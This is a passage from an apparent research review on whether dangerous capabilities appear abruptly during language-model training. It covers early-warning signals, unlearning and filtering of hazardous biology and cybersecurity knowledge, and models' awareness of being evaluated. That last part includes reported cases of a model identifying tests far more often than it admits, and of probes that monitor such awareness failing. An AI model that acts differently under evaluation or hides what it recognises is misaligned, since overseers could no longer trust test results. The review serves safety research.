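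The additions behind that second result were meant to make counting more complex, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a theory of infinitesimal shifts. The theory concerns the solutions that data favour, and they describe its link to ordinary training as a hypothesis.

The experiment shows how hard it can be to find the right examples for a data-relative measure. The researchers needed 30 trained networks that ranged from one solution to the other, and they already knew what the two solutions were. Specialists can assemble suitable text for hazardous knowledge. For deception, a developer would need examples that elicit deception, not just discussion of lying, and might have to get them from a model that already deceives. Developers also can't assemble a dataset for a danger nobody has thought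 of.

### Warning signals borrowed from physics

Ecologists who want to predict the collapse of a fishery or the clouding of a lake face a similar problem, and they use a content-blind alarm that comes from physics. A stable system recovers from small disturbances, but it recovers more slowly as it nears the point where its state stops being stable. This is critical slowing down. A simple model is

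$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the stable state. With $a = 0.5$, a disturbance halves at every step, and the variance of $x$ is 1.3 times that of the noise. With $a = 0.95$, halving takes about 14 steps and the variance is about 10 times that of the noise. An observer would therefore see rising variance and a stronger correlation between successive values.

Close to such a point, a lake and a fishery can both follow this equation, even though they have little else in common. The signal is therefore widely useful, but it gives information only about $a$, not about what the system will become. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, conclude that it indicates an approach to instability but not the timing, size or nature of the change. It can also precede harmless, gradual changes, and some abrupt changes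 happen without it.

The warning signal can appear even when no critical point exists. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated twelve ordinary curves of growth and decay with constant noise. Seven produced rising variance and correlation, including the S-shaped curve of logistic growth, which resembles many learning curves. Subtracting the overall trend removed the false alarms, but they left open whether it might also remove true ones.

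Several measures that ignore the content of what is learned give early warning in neural networks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a network's activations effectively use, in six models with up to 151 million parameters. RankMe changed suddenly before a model learned each task that was hard for its size, but gave no such warning for easy tasks. The LLC showed no distinct event beforehand. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measured how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On a task of translating commands into actions, this quantity spiked before accuracy jumped in all 11 runs with a detectable spike. All these tasks were harmless, so at best a developer could infer from these signals that a model is about to learn some skill.

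False alarms are harder to avoid than these results suggest. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested warning signals on runs in which the skill could not form. One content-blind signal had seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it also went off in runs that never generalised, and it responded mainly to changes Howe had made to the training.

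A signal based on a known mechanism did better. In 30 small transformers, the formation of a previous-token head, which induction heads rely on, predicted induction, typically 975 steps in advance. Howe then built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked induction in ten runs. The signal still raised an alarm in all ten. These false alarms stopped once Howe also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour. A useful alarm therefore depended on knowing both the mechanism and the behaviour to expect, and Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

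Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, hopes for a general measure that would apply to alignment. Truong proposes that alignment changes when a system's internal model of itself becomes accurate and influential enough to guide what the system does next. This is speculative, since Truong calls the main scaling relations conjectures and the threshold still needs to be measured directly over full training runs. Even if the threshold were confirmed, it would indicate self-modelling, which a harmless assistant might also need.

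### Is an S-shaped curve a phase transition?

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* predicted that phase transitions in neural networks would be easy to find because, at some phase transitions in physics, measurable quantities grow without limit. Whether this applies to neural networks depends on what "phase transition" means. In physics, it is a change in the state a system settles into as some condition, such as temperature, passes a critical value. The paper acknowledged that a single particle has no meaningful phase transition in physics, and that a single training run resembles a single particle.

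In a public discussion of the agenda, one sceptic accepted that S-shaped loss curves occur in realistic networks but saw no clear case of a phase transition in the physical sense. Such curves can arise simply because two parts of a network are useless without each other. Suppose two weights, $a$ and $b$, must multiply to 1, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. If they start out equal, then under gradient descent with very small steps their product $p = ab$ follows

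$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

which is exactly logistic growth. Starting from one millionth, $p$ takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% and only another 2.2 to reach 90%. The curve looks like a long wait and a sudden jump, yet the rule never changes and no rival solution takes over.

One of the agenda's researchers replied that there are two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, training stays near one flat point of the loss landscape for a while and then moves to another. The sceptic agreed that the example with two weights is a transition of this kind. A Bayesian transition is the switch between favoured solutions that singular learning theory describes. Both kinds depend on the same points in the landscape, so a dynamical transition may have an underlying Bayesian one. This mainly requires the later solution to have a higher LLC as well as a lower loss, which researchers can check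 by estimating LLCs. The researcher acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

Later theory supports using "phase transition" in its physical sense for at least one component. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax, the standard formula for attention, the favoured solution jumps from one minimum to another at around 300 training examples, and the loss drops abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order transition. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the transition is continuous, and the copying pattern then develops gradually. Ordinary training runs agreed with the theory.

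This result makes transitions more credible but less useful as a signature of danger. The two networks learn the same skill, yet only one jumps, so the type of transition depends on the architecture as well as on what the network learns. A first-order jump may also come without critical slowing down, because the old solution can still be stable when a better one appears. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), physicists in the 1990s found a sharp boundary between what a simple network can and cannot learn. The network's training patterns were random, so they had no subject matter.

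For large models, the evidence depends mostly on interpretation. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of how activations move through Pythia-1.4B jump together between training steps 256 and 512, and interprets this as a phase transition. But these are neighbouring checkpoints, so the change could have taken 10 steps or 250. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats emergence as a hypothesis to test, because an apparent jump may come from the choice of metric, a transition smoothed by the system's finite size, or a new mechanism.

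Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is sudden. They think such shifts matter for safety because, if a hazardous capability can appear soon after an intermediate checkpoint is tested, the results are weak evidence about the final model. That concern applies whichever side is right about the term. The renaming argument also holds in either sense of the term, since training on the paint chart and training on the poison chart produce the same transitions.

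### Four ways the programme could fail

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists four ways transitions could be a poor basis for understanding networks, including these three. They might be too infrequent, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming this way while almost everything else develops gradually. They might be too large, so that researchers have to reinterpret most of the network each time. The paper gives some evidence against this, since networks can perform very well even when training is allowed to change them only along a small number of directions. Transitions might also be too isolated, leaving researchers with well-understood parts but no account of the whole model.

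An alarm for sudden change would be least useful if transitions happened almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to triage them. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning may work like this. During the slow stage of learning, accuracy on individual problems rose in separate S-shaped jumps, each with a peak in the variance of the solution's length. The paper interprets these jumps as many small phase transitions. That goes further than the evidence, since variance also peaks when a model passes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. But the alarm would go off either way, and a training run can include many thousands of problems. If few of the jumps were dangerous, most alarms would be false.

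A reader of the agenda objected early on that detecting and locating transitions would produce constant alarms, so only understanding them would help. One of the researchers answered that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. The large ones are the easiest to see, and the small ones require such sensitive tools that they are unlikely to swamp anyone. But the researcher worried that the transitions that matter for alignment might all be small. Ignoring small transitions keeps alarms manageable, but it helps only if dangerous structure arrives in large ones. A model that already has most of the necessary skills may need only a small change to become dangerous.

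## Is hazardous knowledge acquired differently from other knowledge?

Hazardous knowledge seems the least likely kind of dangerous learned structure to have its own internal signature, because its danger comes from its subject matter. Researchers have mostly studied how models learn ordinary facts and how to remove hazardous ones, so the evidence on whether models acquire the two differently is largely indirect.

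### How models learn facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on each person using wording that had not appeared in that person's training biographies, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

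The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was overall. Their loss then levelled off at the best value possible without information about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, that value would be log 200, or about 5.3. The models began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and it shrank when a few people appeared much more often than the rest.

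During the plateau, the network's answers did not improve, but it was building the attention circuit that brings information from a person's name to the position where the model predicts the attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns taken from one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) explains such plateaus by frequency. The words that all the sentences share occur far more often than any one name, so a model learns them first, and its accuracy jumps once it has also learned the rarest necessary token.

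Models can also fail to learn a fact that appears thousands of times in their training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped when the share was below the threshold for this jump. With a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

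Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited capacity. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the data. Suppose that one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by $a$ if the model spent it there, or the loss on web text by $b$ if it spent it on web text. In a simplified form of their argument, storing biographies pays only if

$$r a > (1-r) b$$

With $a = 0.002$ and $b = 0.001$, a 30% share of biographies gives 0.0006 on the left and 0.0007 on the right, so the gain from web text is larger. At 40% the values are 0.0008 and 0.0006, so the gain from biographies is larger. A larger model has already made the easy gains on web text, so $b$ is smaller and the threshold is lower.

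Learning from natural text is less orderly. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that OLMo-7B, an open model, placed the right name among its ten most likely answers fairly early, and then mainly had to learn to rank it first. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied continued pretraining on new documents. How often an entity appeared was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the updated facts about it, and the models never learned some rare entities.

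These accounts explain learning by a fact's frequency and wording, the model's size and the rest of the training data, not by what the fact could be used for. A model should therefore learn a fact about a toxin in the same way as an equally rare fact about a lichen. Danger could still matter indirectly, because sensitive details are scarce in public text and some developers add technical papers late in training. Models might then learn hazardous facts late, along with other obscure facts.

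### Hazardous knowledge across checkpoints

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a four-option multiple-choice test with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, notes that ordinary pretraining text already covers much of this material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, says the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, so that publishing them does not help an attacker. A high score therefore does not show that a model could help with a weapon, though a low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge to do so.

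No published study appears to have tracked WMDP scores across the checkpoints of an ordinary pretraining run and compared them with scores on matched harmless subjects. Such a study is already possible. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked ordinary facts across 105 checkpoints, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) released intermediate checkpoints of models trained with and without text on hazardous biology. The closest existing comparison is in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which plotted loss on biology against loss on other subjects, including neighbouring ones, at each checkpoint. But that study compared ways to remove knowledge, and it targeted biology as a whole.

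A fair comparison would need harmless questions matched for difficulty and for how often their facts appear in the training data. It would also need questions that can't be answered by test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. An unfiltered model scored 73% on the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which were 32% of the total, and 43% on the rest. A jump in the score during training could therefore come from better test-taking.

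Many of the questions are also fairly harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless, and *Token Buncher* (2025) describes a significant portion of the whole test as benign specialised knowledge.

### Why dangerous and harmless science overlap

An account of how a virus enters a cell explains both how an infection starts and how a drug might prevent it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) says that hazardous and harmless knowledge in fields such as virology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A network that predicts text well probably learns the shared part once and uses it for both.

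In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) describes how harmful and harmless requests would overlap inside a transformer. The early and middle layers build general concepts from shared words, and the requests diverge mainly in later layers. Individual neurons and attention heads also contribute to many unrelated concepts, so changing them for one subject disturbs others. Ronchetti acknowledges not measuring how close the paired requests are in activation space.

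Lee and colleagues compared activations in versions of Qwen2.5-14B that they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. They took the 5,120 activation values at one late layer just before each answer and reduced them to the two dimensions along which they varied most. In those two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions. The main axis ran almost exactly from the average virology question to the average WMDP question, so it separates the two sets on average, but many harmless questions lie at its hazardous end. Some of the overlap may come from harmless questions in WMDP, and the two sets could also differ in the 5,118 dimensions left out.

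### Unlearning and its side effects

Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge can show whether it is separable from other knowledge, in any of three senses. Developers might be able to leave it out of the training data, they might be able to force it into its own parameters, or the network might store it separately without being trained to. Only the third would give a monitor a natural signature, because the first two require someone to label the hazardous text first.

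Unlearning methods bear most directly on whether ordinary training separates hazardous knowledge from other knowledge, because they try to remove hazardous knowledge from an ordinarily trained model. One standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction while holding those for harmless text in place. Lee and colleagues applied it to five models. Their MMLU average covers biology, virology and subjects outside science.

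| Model | WMDP biology, before and after RMU | MMLU average, before and after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% → 22.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% → 33.5% | 75.8% → 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% → 28.0% | 63.9% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8% → 37.0% | 71.9% → 51.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% → 29.7% | 73.2% → 52.0% |

Every model lost some harmless ability, and two lost about 20 points. When Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B without answer options, RMU lowered its accuracy on harmless virology questions from 34% to 25%. A second method, negative preference optimization, lowered it to 5%.

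Ronchetti tried to avoid this damage by finding the directions that harmless requests occupy and allowing only changes that do not affect them. If hazardous knowledge lay in other directions, this should have removed it with little loss of general ability. At the main setting, the WMDP cybersecurity score hardly changed in three of four models. In the fourth, Granite-4.2-3B, one version of the method cut the score from 38% to 28%, but the MMLU score fell from 52% to 32%. No setting that cut the hazard score substantially left MMLU intact. However, Ronchetti changed only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, while earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues summarise places stored facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, so the method may have missed much of the knowledge.

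One result points the other way. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while a model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU fell by less than one point. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so it could miss damage to harmless cybersecurity. If 20 of every 128 questions are harmless, a perfectly selective method should leave the model guessing on 108 and answering the other 20 at its old rate:

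$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.431}{128} \approx 0.278$$

The actual score is slightly lower, which hints that some harmless knowledge went too, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

Damage from unlearning is also imperfect evidence about where knowledge lies, because a method can fail to remove the target knowledge and still damage related knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score from 83% to 44%, but 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning brought it back to 78%, so most of the knowledge had remained in the model. The results make it unlikely, though still possible, that hazardous knowledge separates from other knowledge by default. In a pruning experiment on harmful output, factual knowledge did not separate either.

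### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms by using another language model to extract them from about 15,000 papers on hazard-related biology. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

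The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on two versions of the WMDP biology test designed to prevent guessing from the options. The strictly filtered model scored 29.9% on these tests (chance is 25%) and 43.2% on MMLU, compared with 44.9% on MMLU for the unfiltered model. In the final stage of pretraining, a gentler version of the filter sent flagged documents to a trained classifier and discarded only those it rejected. The model trained this way scored 30.4% on the biology tests and 44.8% on MMLU. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazard-related papers far better than models with safeguards added after training.

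Developers can leave much of this hazardous knowledge out of a model with little loss of general ability, which shows that the knowledge comes from a fairly small set of documents. It doesn't show that a network trained on those documents stores the knowledge in a separate place. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because they come from few documents, and that it would work less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can express without precise knowledge.

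Even the documents were hard to separate into hazardous and harmless. The term list flagged 98% of the hazard-related documents in a test set with many near misses, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. When O'Brien and colleagues chose subjects to measure knowledge of harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with WMDP. A detector that uses the network's activations would face the same limit on precision if the activations overlap as the texts do.

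### Giving knowledge its own parameters

Developers can also train a network on hazardous text but control which parts of the network change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this in a 700-million-parameter transformer by confining the updates from 20 virology-related words, such as "DNA" and "vaccine", to a small set of units. The researchers then deleted those units and retrained the model on some virology. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on hazard-related biology papers but only 0.032 higher on general web text, so routing 20 common words had confined much of the subject to those units.

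Shilov and colleagues extended the idea to a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Articles marked as biology could update only a reserved set of parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. Relearning the biology then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, as many as after strict data filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. In a smaller experiment, they reserved parameters for Spanish in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Once a subject has its own parameters, training tends to store more of the subject there, and even unmarked Spanish text mainly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish.

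Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module made the model perform about as poorly on that subject as a model trained without the relevant data. In another experiment, the same method isolated topics in children's stories, including encounters with aliens. Because the researchers' labels determined what was separated, and the method worked on harmless subjects such as Lisp too, these results don't show that hazardous knowledge has a natural boundary.

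These methods control training from the start. Jin and colleagues began with models that had already learned everything together, so their results say more about how knowledge sits by default. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. For each expert they compared how often the router chose it for hazardous text and for general text:

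$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

An expert that handles 12% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones scores 0.07, the difference between the two shares. The researchers copied the highest-scoring experts, trained the model to store hazardous knowledge in the copies, and then removed the copies. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After further standard fine-tuning, the released version scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the model after RMU and the same fine-tuning.

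The differences in $\Delta_i$ show that these models specialise to some extent without being explicitly trained to. But comparing hazardous biology with general text mostly reveals which experts handle biology, and a test for danger would need harmless biology in place of general text. Two details of the method also suggest that hazardous knowledge is not stored separately by default. Jin and colleagues did not just switch off the original high-scoring experts because, they say, this would severely damage general ability. And after they removed the copies, enough hazardous knowledge remained in the rest of the network that they had to apply a light round of RMU.

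### Hazard scores and general ability

Even if hazardous knowledge has no natural signature, a monitor can still look for hazardous content in a model's activations. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) translated the intermediate activations of finished models into words and counted those that named harmful goals or methods. They compared models that had received only safety training with models that had trained on 1,000 harmful examples before safety training. Both groups refused harmful requests about equally often, but at all three sizes tested, the activations of the second group produced more of these words on average. The second group also had an extra round of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harmful examples. It still shows that counting harmful words in activations can detect differences between models that do not appear in their refusal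 rates.

In pretraining, such a readout would have to distinguish growth in hazardous knowledge from general improvement. Across the five models in the table above, before unlearning, WMDP biology scores correlate with the MMLU average at about 0.96, though that average includes biology, which makes a close match more likely. Across Ronchetti's four unmodified models, WMDP cybersecurity scores correlate with the whole of MMLU at about 0.99. A straight line fitted to those four predicts each hazard score to within about one point, with the hazard score rising about 5 points for every 10 on MMLU. Four or five models are far too few to establish exactly how strong the relationship is, and several of them come from the same family.

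Larger models that specialise in other work show the same tendency. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two programming models scored 78% and 83% on WMDP biology, against 86% for two general models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports 84% for another general model. Evidently a model does not need special biology training to do well on this test.

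The correlation probably reflects shared training data as well as shared skills, since most developers use broad collections of web text that contain both hazardous and ordinary science. Filtering the data weakens it. O'Brien and colleagues lowered hazard scores by about 10 points this way, while MMLU fell by less than 2. This suggests that developers could learn more by comparing a model's WMDP score with the one its general ability predicts than by monitoring the WMDP score alone, which would rise in almost any successful training run. An unexpectedly high score might mean that the training data contained an unusual number of papers on dangerous pathogens, but a large collection of harmless virology textbooks could have the same effect.

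## Does situational awareness appear in a transition of its own?

Situational awareness depends partly on facts that a model learns like any others. To recognise a test, a model has to know that developers test language models, and it helps to know what the tests look like. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering text about specific evaluations and oversight mechanisms out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about hazardous biology. Cam acknowledges that the case for this relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. A model also has to apply its knowledge of tests to the prompt in front of it. If models began to do so abruptly, developers would have a definite event to watch for.

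### Representing a test and mentioning it

Evaluation awareness can show in a model's activations, words or behaviour, for example when it refuses more requests during tests. Some kinds of deception would depend on such a change in behaviour.

Situational awareness can show in one of these without the others. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who tracked only the models' remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

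### Mentions of testing in OLMo 3

The most detailed record of how such remarks develop comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. The 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 share a base model and the data for every later stage. They differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), yet it mentions nearly twice as often that it is being tested. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tried to find where in training these mentions became more frequent.

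Each checkpoint answered the same 444 adversarial requests from five safety benchmarks, eight times each. A second language model judged whether the reasoning text raised the possibility that the request was a test. At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, only about 1.2% of reasoning texts did. By then, the share of responses that followed the required reasoning format had risen from 0 to 68%, so the model had learned to write reasoning texts but rarely used them to discuss whether it was being tested.

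Mentions were common throughout supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but declined slightly over the stage. They were much rarer after direct preference optimization (DPO). During RLVR they rose again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average between steps 50 and 2,300. They more than doubled on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, but from the lowest starting level.

Bharadwaj and Kirk looked for the cause in the training data. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, and applied the same judge to the answers. Of the answers that SFT trains the model to imitate, 21% mentioned testing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these answers, so OLMo 3 probably acquired much of its habit by copying them. In the DPO data, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned testing.

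The figures explain the rise with SFT better than the fall with DPO. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for an answer, $p_0$ is its probability at the start of the stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the difference between the two answers matters. If mentions occur independently in each answer, the preferred answer alone has one in about 7.9% of pairs, and the rejected answer alone has one in about 1.5%. Pairs that favour mentioning tests therefore outnumber pairs that discourage it by about five to one, and DPO should have made mentions more common.

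Bharadwaj and Kirk noticed this puzzle and suggest that the model still learned from many preferred answers without mentions, since 8% is well below 21%. That would explain the fall if DPO simply imitated the preferred answers. But the rejected answers lacked mentions even more often, so some other difference between the answers may have caused the fall. They could not do a comparable analysis for RLVR because OLMo's developers did not release the responses the model produced during that stage.

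*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured mentions in the same model family with different prompts. The researchers sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A language model scored each response from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for behaviour adapted to the test. The table gives the share of responses that scored above 0.

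| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The rise with SFT and the later rise in the 32B model appear here too. The fall with DPO appears only in the 7B model, so it may depend on the prompts. The rise with SFT is weaker evidence of awareness than it looks, because it comes entirely from responses that the judge called weak or ambiguous. Responses with explicit awareness or adapted behaviour were rarer after SFT than in the base models, and did not exceed 0.6% at any stage.

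A model's mentions of being tested matter for safety mainly if it behaves differently when it makes them. Comparing responses across different prompts would exaggerate the link, because the prompts that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same Fortress question with and without a mention. Mentions seemed to become more strongly associated with refusal over RLVR, but the strength of the association varied a lot between checkpoints. They found no clear trend during SFT.

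### A direction that exists before fine-tuning

Heidari and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates tests from real use. They took 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, once with wording for a real user and once with wording for an evaluator. The direction at each layer is the average difference between the activations at the last token:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

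They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along $v$, and checked whether the score separated MASK prompts from real conversations. In all six models tested (7 to 49 billion parameters), the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. In the OLMo models, the probe already worked on the base checkpoint, improved after SFT, and then changed little.

The direction itself followed the same pattern. SFT turned a direction that already existed, and the later stages hardly moved it. The angle between the base checkpoint's direction and those of the later checkpoints was about 44 degrees in the 7B model (cosine 0.72) and 34 degrees in the 32B model (cosine 0.83). Among the checkpoints after SFT, the directions differed by less than 4 degrees (cosine at least 0.998).

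A developer could detect such a turn, but it may have little to do with tests. SFT also teaches a model how to handle conversations, and that could turn many directions at once. The developer could compare the turn with what happens to the direction for a harmless distinction, such as formal versus casual requests. If that direction also turned by 40 degrees during SFT and then stayed in place, the change would only mark when the model became an assistant.

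The probe's score was a poor guide to which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Across all six models and all layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19. Some of this weakness is inevitable when mentions are so rare. If a share $p$ of responses contains a mention, even a probe that ranked every one of these above all the others would reach a rank correlation of only

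$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This gives about 0.41 for OLMo 3 32B, where $p$ is 6.1%, and about 0.07 for the model with the fewest mentions, where $p$ is 0.17%. A comparison with random directions avoids this problem, and in four of the six models the best correlation for random directions was still higher than the probe's.

Even so, the direction can influence what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side, the average judge score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to 0.2 points in OLMo 3 32B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Some of these pushes were as large as the activations, and strong pushes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. The experiment supports a causal link between the direction and talk of testing, but ordinary variation along the direction may be too small to trigger such talk.

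### A test or the format of a test?

Test prompts often have numbered options and a single right answer, so a probe for tests can succeed by reading the layout alone.

Devbunova (2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) separated the layout of prompts from their purpose in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set of prompts consisted of real user requests that a language model had rewritten as exam questions. Another used opening lines from a dialogue-understanding test, which read like ordinary conversation. Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so that layout no longer indicated which prompts were tests. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

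| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to the exam format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without that format, did not trigger it. An alarm based on this kind of probe would respond to a model learning what a multiple-choice question looks like, which is a harmless skill.

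The second probe's success suggests that activations contain something beyond layout, but it is unclear what. All the examples of real use came from one collection of conversations, so the probe may have learned the topics in that collection. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use. AdvBench was one of the benchmarks on which Bharadwaj and Kirk recorded mentions of testing, though in a different model.

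Heidari and colleagues' probe is less exposed to this problem because the task and style stay the same within each of its 16 pairs. It could still track the vocabulary of evaluation. They acknowledge that the prompts they used to check the probe also differed in topic, style and length.

Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test has the same problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, because it mostly judged by format.

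Nayan and colleagues then correlated their measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation across models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. A model that is good at spotting tests therefore does not necessarily have an especially clear internal direction for tests. A single score for evaluation awareness would hide these differences, and a study that tracks only one measure through training could miss a jump in another.

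### Growth with model size

Larger models seem to represent tests more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and takes the AUROC of the best probe in each. If $N$ is the number of parameters, its result has the form

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \approx cN^k$$

with constants $c$ and $k$, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance from guessing by the same factor. Such a law must eventually fail, since the distance cannot exceed 0.5. The choice of the best layer also favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. And the Qwen models did not follow the trend, which is why the analysis leaves them out.

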